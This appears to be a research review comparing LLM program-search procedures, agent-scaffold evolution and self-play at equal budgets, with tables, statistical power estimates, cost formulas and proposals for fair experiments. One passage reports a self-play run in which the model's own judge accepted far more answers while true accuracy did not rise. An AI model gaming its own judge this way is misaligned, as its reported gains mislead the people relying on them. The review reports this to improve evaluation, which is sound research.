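Several teams have compared search procedures at equal budgets, and none has found one that wins on every task. Simple procedures often do as well as elaborate ones. Revising programs in response to test results often beats generating new ones from scratch, but the prompt, the model and the problem setup can matter more than the rule for choosing what to revise. Nearly all of this evidence comes from program search, so it doesn't help much in comparing self-play with agents that rewrite their own code.

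### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

In February 2026, Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve and two much simpler methods $20 each per problem on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. The simpler methods were independent sampling and sequential sampling. Sequential sampling writes 20 programs from scratch, then 20 more with three of the earlier ones in the prompt, and starts again after ten such generations. It picks the three at random from the programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores. All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and prompts with few hints. The table shows five of the nine problems and includes AlphaEvolve's results only for reference, because its budget is unknown.

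| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| Heilbronn problem (higher) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

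Compared with ShinkaEvolve on nine problems, independent sampling won two, tied two and lost five, while sequential sampling won four, tied two and lost three. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem, and another run could change several of these results. The average rank was 1.9 for ShinkaEvolve and 1.8 for sequential sampling, essentially a tie.

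A tie at $20 might not last at a larger budget. On the kissing number problem, which is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size, all three methods fell more than 150 spheres short of 592, the record before AlphaEvolve, so the test doesn't show which would do best near the record. Gideoni and colleagues still expect their findings to hold at larger budgets. They cite later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment on proving open theorems and found a very simple system competitive with AlphaEvolve.

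Equal spending also doesn't make a comparison fair if the prompt suits one method better. The expert hints that helped ShinkaEvolve with circle packing lowered the scores of the simple methods, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.6359 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve in particular tends to make. If so, giving every method the same prompt can still favour the method whose inventors wrote the prompt.

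How people formulate a problem can matter even more. The uncertainty inequality concerns how soon a function and its Fourier transform can both stop taking negative values. The original formulation limited programs to functions with four terms, and all the methods, including AlphaEvolve, lowered the bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid rounding errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. None of the searches could have made this change, because people had fixed the formulation in advance.

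### Searches that design agents

Gideoni and colleagues also tested searches that write scaffolds, which is closer to what the Darwin Gödel Machine does. They used ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and ADAS (an earlier system for designing agents) to write scaffolds that answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each scaffold could call GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, up to ten times per question. Each search chose its best scaffold using the 2024 questions, and the researchers then tested that scaffold on the 2025 questions.

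All three searches did worse than a simple majority vote among five or ten of the model's answers. Between the two sets of questions, the searched scaffolds' scores fell by more than 10 points and the majority vote's by only about 5. The 2025 questions are probably harder, but that would affect both methods.

The extra loss is what we would expect from choosing the luckiest scaffold. Each scaffold had answered 30 questions three times, for a total of 90 attempts. If a search tests 50 scaffolds that each have a 30% chance of success on every attempt, their measured scores will typically be off by about 5 points, and the best will score around 41% although it is no better than the others. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the chosen scaffolds ten times per question, the one from ShinkaEvolve had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling.

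Improving the evaluation procedure helped more than improving the search. Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising fifth of the scaffolds with more repetitions before choosing one. Independent sampling then found a better scaffold, about as good as a ten-way majority vote, although a person could have written the majority vote in a few minutes. The result comes from one small model and one competition, where scaffolds may not help much.

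### Thirty procedures against one greedy rule

With one run per problem, it is hard to tell a better method from a lucky one. Gupta and colleagues addressed this in July 2026 by testing 30 search procedures on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. The four models had between 3 and 120 billion parameters, and the three problems were circle packing, the Heilbronn problem and an inequality from mathematical analysis. Within each combination, every procedure had the same number of proposals per run: 1,600 for the two smallest models, 320 for gpt-oss-20b and 160 for gpt-oss-120b.

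The baseline was the greedy rule, which always changes the best program so far. It had 100 runs for each problem with the two smallest models and 30 with the others, enough to estimate how much its results vary by luck. Every other procedure had five runs. To test a procedure on one combination, Gupta and colleagues took its best result, $T$, then drew five baseline runs at random and noted the best of those. They repeated the draw $R=100{,}000$ times and calculated

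$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of draws whose best result is at least } T}{R+1}$$

If 2,000 of the draws do at least as well as the procedure, $p$ is about 0.02, so the baseline would rarely produce such a good result by luck. Gupta and colleagues called a result significant if $p$ was below 0.05.

| Change to the greedy rule | Where it did significantly better |
|---|---|
| Choose among several top programs | Nowhere |
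| Sometimes choose from the whole history | Some combinations, including a 3B model on circle packing and both gpt-oss models on the Heilbronn problem |
| Full OpenEvolve-style search | gpt-oss-20b on the Heilbronn problem |
| UCT or PUCT | Some combinations, mainly on the Heilbronn problem |

Some of these successes may be due to chance. Testing 30 procedures on 12 combinations makes 360 comparisons, and about 18 of those would have p-values below 0.05 by chance if no procedure were better than the baseline. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat the individual results as exploratory. Changes that helped in one setting also did harm in others. Among the steps toward TTT-Discover's search, for example, adding UCT or PUCT brought the largest gains, but expanding several parents at once sometimes reversed them.

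A procedure chosen for a new problem should do well on many problems. For each procedure, Gupta and colleagues estimated the chance that its best results would beat the baseline's on at least 7 of the 12 combinations. A very simple procedure had the highest chance, 91%. It picks the best program to change 80% of the time and otherwise picks any earlier program at random. Its $p$-value across all the combinations was 0.023, but if 30 independent procedures were all equivalent to the baseline, at least one would look this good about 50% of the time. Correcting for the number of procedures raised the $p$-value to 0.678, so no fixed procedure was reliably better than the greedy rule.

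A full OpenEvolve-style search came last, with a 3% chance of beating the baseline on most combinations. The evidence that it is worse than the greedy rule is about as strong as the evidence that the simple random procedure is better, so this comparison would fail the same correction. The budget was counted in proposals instead of tokens, which should have helped OpenEvolve because its prompts are longer. Its extra parts therefore don't seem worth adding on these three problems with these models.

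The study gives weaker support to the conclusion that all the procedures are equally good. With five runs per combination and a strict statistical correction, it could easily have missed a moderate advantage. The result also may not hold elsewhere, because all three tasks are mathematical problems with quick, exact scoring, and the models are much weaker than the best ones now available.

### Moving the budget while the search runs

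If no procedure is best everywhere, it may be better to start several and watch how they do. Gupta and colleagues found that a run's early progress helps predict its final rank. A tenth of the way through, the correlation between a run's current rank and its final rank was between 0 and 0.47, depending on the combination. Halfway through, it was above 0.7 for 11 of the 12 combinations.

They used this to divide a budget equal to five full runs. Their best schedule starts 12 runs with different procedures and keeps the best five after a quarter of a run, the best two after half and the best one after three quarters. The four stages use 12, 5, 2 and 1 quarter-runs, which add up to 20, or five full runs.

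| How to spend five full runs | Average score |
|---|---|
| One procedure chosen at random, five times | 82.49% |
| The greedy rule, five times | 84.35% |
| Five different procedures, once each | 84.54% |
| Twelve procedures, cut to five, two and one | 85.75% |

The comparison with five different procedures is the most useful because it separates the benefit of cutting weak runs from the benefit of variety. All the other schedules in the main results also beat this five-procedure baseline, so the gain does not depend on picking the best schedule afterwards.

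The advantage over the greedy rule is much less even. About 87% of it comes from the Heilbronn problem, and on the other two problems the average gain is only about 0.3 points. Gupta and colleagues also simulated the schedules by drawing from stored runs, so an experiment with fresh runs would be a stronger test.

### How little machinery is enough?

The greedy rule can be a competitive method as well as a baseline. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tested almost the same rule, called hill sampling, on three mathematical problems. In the main version, a model generates 512 edits of the best program in each round, and an edit replaces that program if it scores at least as well. With equal numbers of model outputs and three runs per method, hill sampling had the best results of all the methods tested on circle packing and a problem posed by Paul Erdős. No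 method was clearly ahead on the third problem, about sums and differences of sets.

Hill sampling's circle packing beat the best previously published result by less than eight billionths, so it effectively matched the best elaborate systems. On the Erdős problem, it did slightly better than AlphaEvolve but not as well as TTT-Discover. Beck and colleagues tried adding parts to it on that problem, such as separate subpopulations, a varied set of earlier programs and the output of the executed code, but none brought a significant advantage.

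On the problem with sets, all the methods reached about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score. The starting program limited them because it searched only whole numbers below 250, whereas the best known sets are sparse and can contain numbers in the millions. In a separate run with a different model, no starting program and a hint about sparse sets, hill sampling reached 99%. As with the uncertainty inequality, what people supplied at the start mattered more than the choice of search method.

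Hill sampling and the study by Gupta and colleagues both counted model outputs. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) counted tokens instead, so the longer prompts of elaborate procedures use up more of the budget. Each method got 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6 for each of 40 programming contest problems from ALE-Bench. Every method started from the problem statement alone and had three runs. The researchers recorded their predictions in advance.

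| Method | Average score | Programs tested per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Independent refinement | 1,560 | 54 |
| FlashEvolve | 1,542 | 41 |
| Sequential refinement | 1,458 | 36 |
| AIDE | 1,429 | 47 |
| Independent sampling | 1,426 | 96 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 1,402 | 27 |

Independent refinement writes a program, revises it up to five times using test results, and then starts over. It beat independent sampling by 133 points although it tested far fewer programs. FlashEvolve, the researchers' own method, adds rules for building on the best program, abandoning stalled attempts, and keeping notes. Xu and colleagues report that these additions brought no detectable gain, so the benefit came from revision itself.

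ShinkaEvolve tested few programs because almost half of each prompt consisted of earlier programs for inspiration. But this only partly explains its low score. In another set of runs, Xu and colleagues gave it twice as many tokens, enough to test 47 programs, and it still scored 108 points less than FlashEvolve did with 39. They used their own adaptation of ShinkaEvolve, so its developers might have got better results. However, when Gideoni and colleagues tested it on ALE-Bench, both of their simple methods also beat it on eight of ten problems with 50 programs each.

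The advantage of revision over independent sampling varies with the task. Revision led by 260 points on the ten contest problems that Xu and colleagues had used to develop FlashEvolve, but by only 67 on the other 30, which was not statistically significant. Its leads on two other sets of problems were not significant either. With GPT-5.2, independent refinement led sampling by 78 points, and with Gemini 3 Flash, all the methods had similar scores.

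Smith found an even less favourable result for an elaborate loop. Smith built an agent that follows the scientific method. It must state a hypothesis and predict the score before writing each program, then explain any difference between the prediction and the result. The task was to write an algorithm to find short patterns in DNA where proteins bind. In an experiment planned in advance, seven of ten versions of the loop failed to beat independent samples from the same model. The full version did worse than independent sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version saw only the problem, the required interface and its last attempt. Only one researcher tested this, on one task, but the result is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that a short revision loop can do better than one with many added parts.

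### Where elaborate search earns its cost

A better rule for choosing programs cannot help much if the edits are poor. Toledo and colleagues studied this at Meta in 2025 on MLE-bench, the set of Kaggle competitions. They separated an agent's search rule from its operators, the procedures it uses to draft, debug and improve a script. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), replacing AIDE's greedy rule with tree search or an evolutionary algorithm helped only marginally while the agent kept AIDE's operators. Toledo and colleagues identified the operators as a key bottleneck. They also found that scores on the data used during the search could differ from scores on the final test, which can lead any search rule to choose the wrong script.

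The structure of the task also matters. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents on machine-learning research, which involves proposing and testing ideas. A simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree-search agent, and both did much better than the other four. Greedy search tended to do better on tasks where many different changes would help, and tree search and evolution on tasks where few would. This makes sense because a greedy search rarely gets stuck if one edit in three is an improvement, but it may waste hundreds of attempts on the same program if only one in 300 is. An agent that began exploring more broadly when progress stopped beat all six. That supports the explanation, although the switch could also help for other reasons.

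The Heilbronn problem seems to reward long chains of edits. In the token comparison by Oved and colleagues, evolution had its largest lead over independent sampling on this problem. Most of the gain from Gupta and colleagues' changing schedule also came from it. In the $20 test, independent sampling had the worst result on this problem, but the best result came from sequential sampling rather than ShinkaEvolve. Sequential sampling is a simple method that can also produce long chains of edits.

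*Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models* (Pirazzini and Lange, 2026) gives more direct evidence in favour of evolution. It uses ShinkaEvolve to search for faster programs for least squares, the standard way to fit a straight-line relationship to data. The paper compares five ways to divide a budget of 200 programs: one evolutionary run of 200, two runs of 100, five of 40, ten of 20, or 200 independent samples. The model saw the same good starting program in every case.

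On both tasks, the single long run produced a program about 15% faster than the best independent sample. On the first task, that program was also 23% faster than the best from two runs of 100. Those two runs did worse than no evolution, so luck probably had some influence. On the second task, ten short runs did about as well as one long run. Counting programs instead of tokens also favours evolution. Still, a 15% gain is valuable in a program that will run thousands of times, and a search costs only about $10.

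Here, too, the prompt had a larger effect than the search. When Pirazzini and Lange gave the model less context and a basic starting program, none of 200 independent samples improved on that program for either task.

### Comparisons across families

These experiments mostly compare search procedures with each other. Two of them go a little further and involve methods from other families.

Beck and colleagues compared search with training, giving each the same number of model outputs. Their training method, evolution strategies, makes many copies of a model with small random changes to the parameters, scores the programs each copy writes, and moves the original model towards the changes that did well. On circle packing, training raised the average score but lowered the best score. Search needs only one excellent program, and a model trained to write good programs reliably may write fewer exceptional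 ones. Hill sampling achieved the highest best score, followed by ordinary repeated sampling, random changes to the model without learning, and training.

This is evidence against only one kind of training. TTT-Discover uses a different method, and on a GPU kernel its combination of search and training did much better than search alone. Neither system uses self-play, because people supplied the problems. Comparing methods at equal numbers of outputs also leaves out the compute used to update the model. A trained model might also be useful for later problems in a way that a single program is not.

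The other comparison involves AIDE², the nested system that rewrote a research agent over eight days. Xu and colleagues ran their methods on ten ALE-Bench problems under the same conditions AIDE²'s inventors had used, with Gemini 3 Flash and $5 per problem. Independent refinement scored 1,566 and FlashEvolve 1,480, while the rewritten agent's published score was 1,790. The test setup can't explain the gap, since the two teams' versions of the original AIDE differed by only 43 points.

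But the $5 does not include the eight days of rewriting by a stronger model. If the rewriting costs $C$ and the agent then works on $M$ problems, the true cost per problem is

$$5+\frac{C}{M}$$

If the rewriting cost a hypothetical $5,000, the total would be $505 per problem for ten problems and $5.50 per problem for 10,000. Evolving an agent may be a poor choice for one problem but an excellent one for a company with thousands. To find the break-even point, someone would have to give ordinary program search the same total budget, including the cost of the rewriting.

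None of these studies compares self-play with agent evolution at an equal budget. Their results can help someone choose between OpenEvolve and a greedy search for a geometry problem, but not between evolving an agent's scaffold and training its model.

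## What evidence would favour one approach over another?

To compare self-play, agent evolution and program search, researchers would have to give each method the same starting model and total budget, then test the results on the same hidden problems. These steps are familiar, but few studies combine them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 37% compared their method with an alternative given the same budget. In 22%, the researchers repeated the whole process and tested the results independently, though the share was 14% in a random sample that people checked by hand. Six of the 90 studies included a comparison with matched budgets, repeated runs and independent tests between rounds.

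### A comparison across families

The starting model would need open weights, because self-play has to change its parameters. Programming contests like those in ALE-Bench would suit every family of methods. A program search can work on each problem directly, an agent can rewrite its scaffold using practice problems, and a model can train itself on Python puzzles before it is given any contest problems.

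All the methods should have the same tools and the same information about the problems. An identical prompt doesn't guarantee this, since the hints that helped ShinkaEvolve with circle packing made simpler methods worse. It would be fairer to give every team the same fact sheet and the same small budget for adapting its prompts to practice problems. Someone other than the methods' inventors should choose the tasks before the main runs start. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), a program search, fixed its tasks, budgets and stopping conditions in advance and repeated a run only if the infrastructure failed.

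Some tasks can't distinguish between the methods. *Don't gamble, GAMBLe* (Ellis and Castro, 2026) presents a framework for finding which part of a system is limiting its performance, and reports more than 760 program searches on three problems. One problem was to visit every empty cell of a grid with a sequence of moves that reads the same forwards and backwards. All 286 runs on it scored zero. The models wrote over 120,000 programs, most of them serious attempts, but the evaluator gave no credit for a route that was nearly right.

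| What limits the result | How it shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | No search procedure or budget gets this model to the target | The model |
| Search procedure | The model could write a good enough program, but the search never gives it a prompt that leads to one | The search procedure |
| Budget | The system could reach the target but runs out of attempts | The budget |
| Evaluator | Programs of different quality get the same score | The scoring, for example by adding partial credit |
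| Nothing (saturated) | The score is already close to the best this system can reach | Little, since more runs add almost nothing |

Ellis and Castro infer a model's limit from comparisons because nobody can observe it directly. If very different search procedures end at the same score, the model or the evaluator is probably limiting the score, and reading the programs can show which. A small pilot could use this test to find tasks on which every method would tie, then repair or remove them.

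The final test should use problems that no method has used, because selection alone raises scores even when nothing has improved. Chen, Zhu and Zheng consider a loop that tests 99 useless changes and accepts each one that beats the best score so far. If the measurement errors are independent, the loop will accept about four changes on average. AIDE²'s three runs accepted seven, two and four changes, so these counts are much weaker evidence that AIDE² worked than its results on separate benchmarks are.

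The final grader should also make different mistakes from the judge that guided the search. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a self-play experiment in which the share of answers accepted by the model's own judge rose from 72% to 94%, while a hidden test showed that the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges built on other models accepted many of the same wrong answers, so a judge from another company isn't necessarily independent.

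*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) has separate criteria for task gains, retained abilities and better update procedures. The hidden problems measure only task gains. Experimenters could check for retained abilities by giving each system the same unrelated tasks before and after self-evolution. This check matters most for self-play, because training can affect everything a model does. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), early gains can reverse, and a model may keep its old behaviour while losing the knowledge behind it. Checking for better update procedures requires testing the improver itself.

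### Charging for training and evaluation

Self-play pays for training once, while a program search pays again for every problem. Let $C$ be the cost of training, $c_T$ the cost of solving one problem with the trained model, and $c_S$ the cost of getting an equally good result by search. Training is cheaper if the number of problems exceeds

$$M^*=\frac{C}{c_S-c_T}$$

Counting only generated tokens would understate the compute used in training, because training on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it. Suppose self-play generates 100 million tokens and the model trains on all of them, which together takes as much arithmetic as generating 400 million. If the trained model then needs 0.85 million tokens per problem to match a search that uses 4.85 million, it saves 4 million tokens per problem and offsets the initial compute after 100 problems. If it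 needs as many tokens as the search does, it never offsets that compute.

The same formula applies to evolving a scaffold. The experiment should therefore compare the methods at several workloads, such as one, 100 and 10,000 problems, giving every method the same total budget at each workload. The best method may well depend on the workload. How long the improvement lasts also matters, because a company that replaces its model has to repeat the self-play, whereas an evolved scaffold sometimes works with the new model.

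Evaluating proposed changes to an agent can take more compute than writing them. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) presents a method that changes an agent without measuring its task performance along the way. Repeating the rival searches took about 800 task evaluations each time, and one evaluation can involve several model calls, work in a code repository and a set of tests. A comparison that left out the compute used for evaluation would miss the method's main advantage.

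Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend answering three questions about resources separately. Comparing the finished systems when each uses the same resources to run shows which system is better. Comparing the processes when each gets the same resources for search or training shows which process yields more. Counting all the resources a process used, including those for failed candidates and human work, shows whether it was worth running.

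Giving every method the same budget can also be unfair if that budget is too small for one of them to work. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026), an optimiser needed enough budget to compare a changed scaffold with its parent before it could accept the change. Dividing the budget evenly among four parts of the scaffold left each part with less than this minimum. Spending it on the most important part recovered the gain.

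### How many runs would it take?

The number of runs depends on how large a difference the experiment should be able to detect. Let $d$ be the difference between two methods' average scores, divided by the standard deviation between runs of the same method. The standard formula for the number of runs per method is

$$n\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The table includes a small correction because the standard deviation is estimated from the same runs.

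| Runs per method | Smallest difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 standard deviations |
| 17 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 0.5 |

With five runs per method, an experimenter has only about an 11% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Three runs can be too few to detect any difference. Even if all three runs of one method beat all three of the other, an exact rank test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.1, because two of the 20 possible arrangements are that extreme. Srikanth and colleagues tested AIDE²'s improver with three runs on each side. With five on each side, the smallest possible p-value is 0.008.

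Researchers can easily afford a well-powered comparison of program searches, but not one of coding agents on an expensive benchmark. In the experiments by Oved and colleagues, a program-search run used about 4.85 million tokens on average, so comparing two methods on one task with 64 runs each would take about 620 million tokens. One model used for *AgenticEvolve* costs $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written. At those prices, the comparison would cost between $93 and $372. The same number of runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench, at $22,000 each, would cost about $2.8 million.

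Comparing four methods means testing six pairs, and a standard correction for that many tests raises the number of runs needed to about 100 per method on each task. Ten tasks would then take 4,000 runs and about 19 billion tokens, if every run uses as many tokens as a program search.

Detecting a large difference takes far fewer runs. On Polyglot, the Darwin machine's three full runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points and averaged more than 10 points higher than the single runs of its ablated versions. If the true standard deviation is 2.3 points, the lead is more than four standard deviations, and five runs of each version would be plenty. But with only three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is wide, from about 1.2 to 14 points.

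An average may also be the wrong thing to compare. When Ellis and Castro had models pack irregular shapes into a rectangle, some scores clustered at 44 and 72, and they point out that the mean of 58 describes no actual run. A user would rather know how often a method reaches the higher cluster. Distinguishing a 30% chance of reaching it from a 50% chance takes about 93 runs per method.

More runs on one task can't show that a result holds for other tasks. If a method leads on 9 of 12 tasks, its lead could easily be luck, since a simple sign test gives a p-value of 0.15. The method would have to lead on 10 tasks to bring the p-value below 0.05.

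### Swapping the improver

Experimenters could test the survey's third criterion, better update procedures, by extending the swap test over several rounds. They could save copies of the improver at the start, after 20 rounds and after 40, then give each copy the same budget to work on the same third agent, which none of them has changed before. Hidden tests would score the resulting agents. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* specifies that the improver's update code, its own parameters and its memory of earlier improvements should move with it. Anything it learned only for doing tasks should stay behind.

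The table shows three possible outcomes, in points gained by the third agent.

| Improver saved after | No better | Better, but slowing | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 rounds | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 rounds | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 40 rounds | 4 | 7 | 10 |

Repeating the original run many times wouldn't tell these outcomes apart if each improver only ever worked on the agent that came with it.

One of the few proper swap tests used a system called MetaRSI. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that the original improver raised the score of one copy of a released system by 4.9 points, and the updated improver raised another copy's score by 7.2. This supports the claim that the improver got better, but a single comparison of two improvers can't show that improvements compound.

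The test should include weak and strong starting agents, because no improver can help much when an agent is already near its limit. It should also include more than one model, because the self-improved version of STOP's improver helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) makes a swap test part of the definition of recursion. Every updated improver must outperform the one before it when both have the same starting point and budget. This is very strict, since one bad update among 50 would disqualify a system that improved greatly overall. A rising trend in performance across several saved improvers would be a more reasonable requirement.

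In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) add that an improved improver must help produce its own next improvement. They propose a two-round experiment to test this with robots, because no robot study they reviewed had isolated a gain due to recursion. For software, the old and new improvers could each try to improve a copy of a third improver instead of a task agent. A second swap test would then show which of the resulting improvers was better.

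### Predictions that could fail

A large comparison could show which method performs best without explaining why. To test the theories, researchers would have to write down what each one predicts for new tasks before running the methods on those tasks.

Harris's lineage exponent and the Huxley machine's clade score both imply that an agent's descendants can matter more than its present score. Choosing parents by lineage should therefore help most where an agent's present score predicts its descendants' performance poorly and its lineage predicts it better. Researchers could test this by growing trees from randomly chosen parents and comparing both predictors within the same trees. The Huxley machine's published correlations do not make that comparison. The theory would fail if lineage-based selection had just as large an advantage over score-based selection on tasks where the present score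 was the better predictor.

Deep search, which makes long chains of edits, should do better than independent sampling when edits keep improving the program. Independent sampling has steeply diminishing returns. If the scores of fresh programs follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above it. Suppose a search starts from an average program and each edit has a 1% chance of adding 0.1 standard deviations. On average, it gains 1 standard deviation from 1,000 edits and 10 from 10,000, and it overtakes sampling after about 3,600 attempts. If an edit uses six times as many tokens as a sample, the search needs about 4,000 edits to overtake sampling, which could produce 24,000 programs with the same tokens. But if edits stop helping after a total gain of 3 standard deviations, the search never overtakes sampling.

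Researchers could therefore use a pilot to measure how often edits still improve the best program late in a run. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) defines $V(C,T)$ as the expected best score from $C$ model calls spread over $T$ generations. The value of $T$ that maximises $V$ should be larger on tasks where late edits still help. If the pilot did not predict the best $T$ on new tasks, the explanation would be wrong. The Heilbronn problem can't serve as a test because results on it suggested the explanation.

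Self-play should stall as the verification gap closes, at least when the model judges its own answers. Song and colleagues' inequality is not enough to support this prediction, because it sets only a minimum for the gain in each round. The prediction also assumes that the gap is the only source of the gain. It would be wrong if accuracy on hidden questions kept rising for several rounds after the gap had reached zero. These tests need many questions, because with 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points, and a gain of half a point per round would look like a stall.

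Adding an outside checker after progress stops would also test the same idea. If a closed gap caused the stall, progress should resume. If progress didn't resume, something else would be the bottleneck, such as a shortage of new tasks. A system like Absolute Zero has an exact checker from the start, so this theory doesn't predict that it will stall when the model's own judgement stops helping.

### Theory, tuning or problem setup?

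If predictions like these held on new tasks, a predictive theory would look attainable. Ellis and Castro prove that the best score so far does not determine a run's chance of further progress, because two runs with the same best score may give the model different earlier programs. A forecast therefore needs more information than the best score, but the theorem doesn't rule out a useful forecast. Gupta and colleagues found that a run's rank halfway through is a good guide to its final rank. To be useful, a theory would need to beat a simple rule such as "always use independent refinement" on tasks not used to develop it.

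Gupta and colleagues conclude more modestly from their own experiments that the search procedure is a setting to tune for each model and problem. Ellis and Castro's shape-packing results support this. With Claude Opus 4.6, EvoX raised the median score by 46 points compared with a greedy search, while AdaEvolve lowered it by 5. With GPT-5.4, AdaEvolve lowered the median from 28.7 to zero. A theory could still help with tuning if it made it possible to predict the best setting from measurements that take little compute. Without one, users have to do trial runs, as in Gupta and colleagues' schedule, which starts several procedures and cuts the weak ones. A fair comparison would include the compute used in those runs.

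A third view is that the model, the evaluator and the problem formulation matter more than the method. Gideoni and colleagues' change to the uncertainty inequality is good evidence for this, because it helped every method far more than switching between methods did. The grid problem is also good evidence, because no search procedure could make up for an evaluator that gave every program a zero. The choice of model also had large effects in the shape-packing experiment, though not always in the expected direction. With the same greedy search, the median score was 21.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.0 for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model.

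To measure which influence is largest, researchers could test all 81 combinations of, say, three models, three evaluators, three formulations and three methods. They could then calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from each choice and how much from particular pairings. The answer would depend on the options they included. One small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, never scored above 3.07 at packing shapes, and adding several models like it would make the choice of model seem to matter more than anything else. Researchers should therefore include only options that a user would seriously consider. For program search, the existing evidence favours working on the evaluator and the formulation before tuning the search procedure. Researchers have not yet collected comparable evidence for the choice between self-play and agent evolution.
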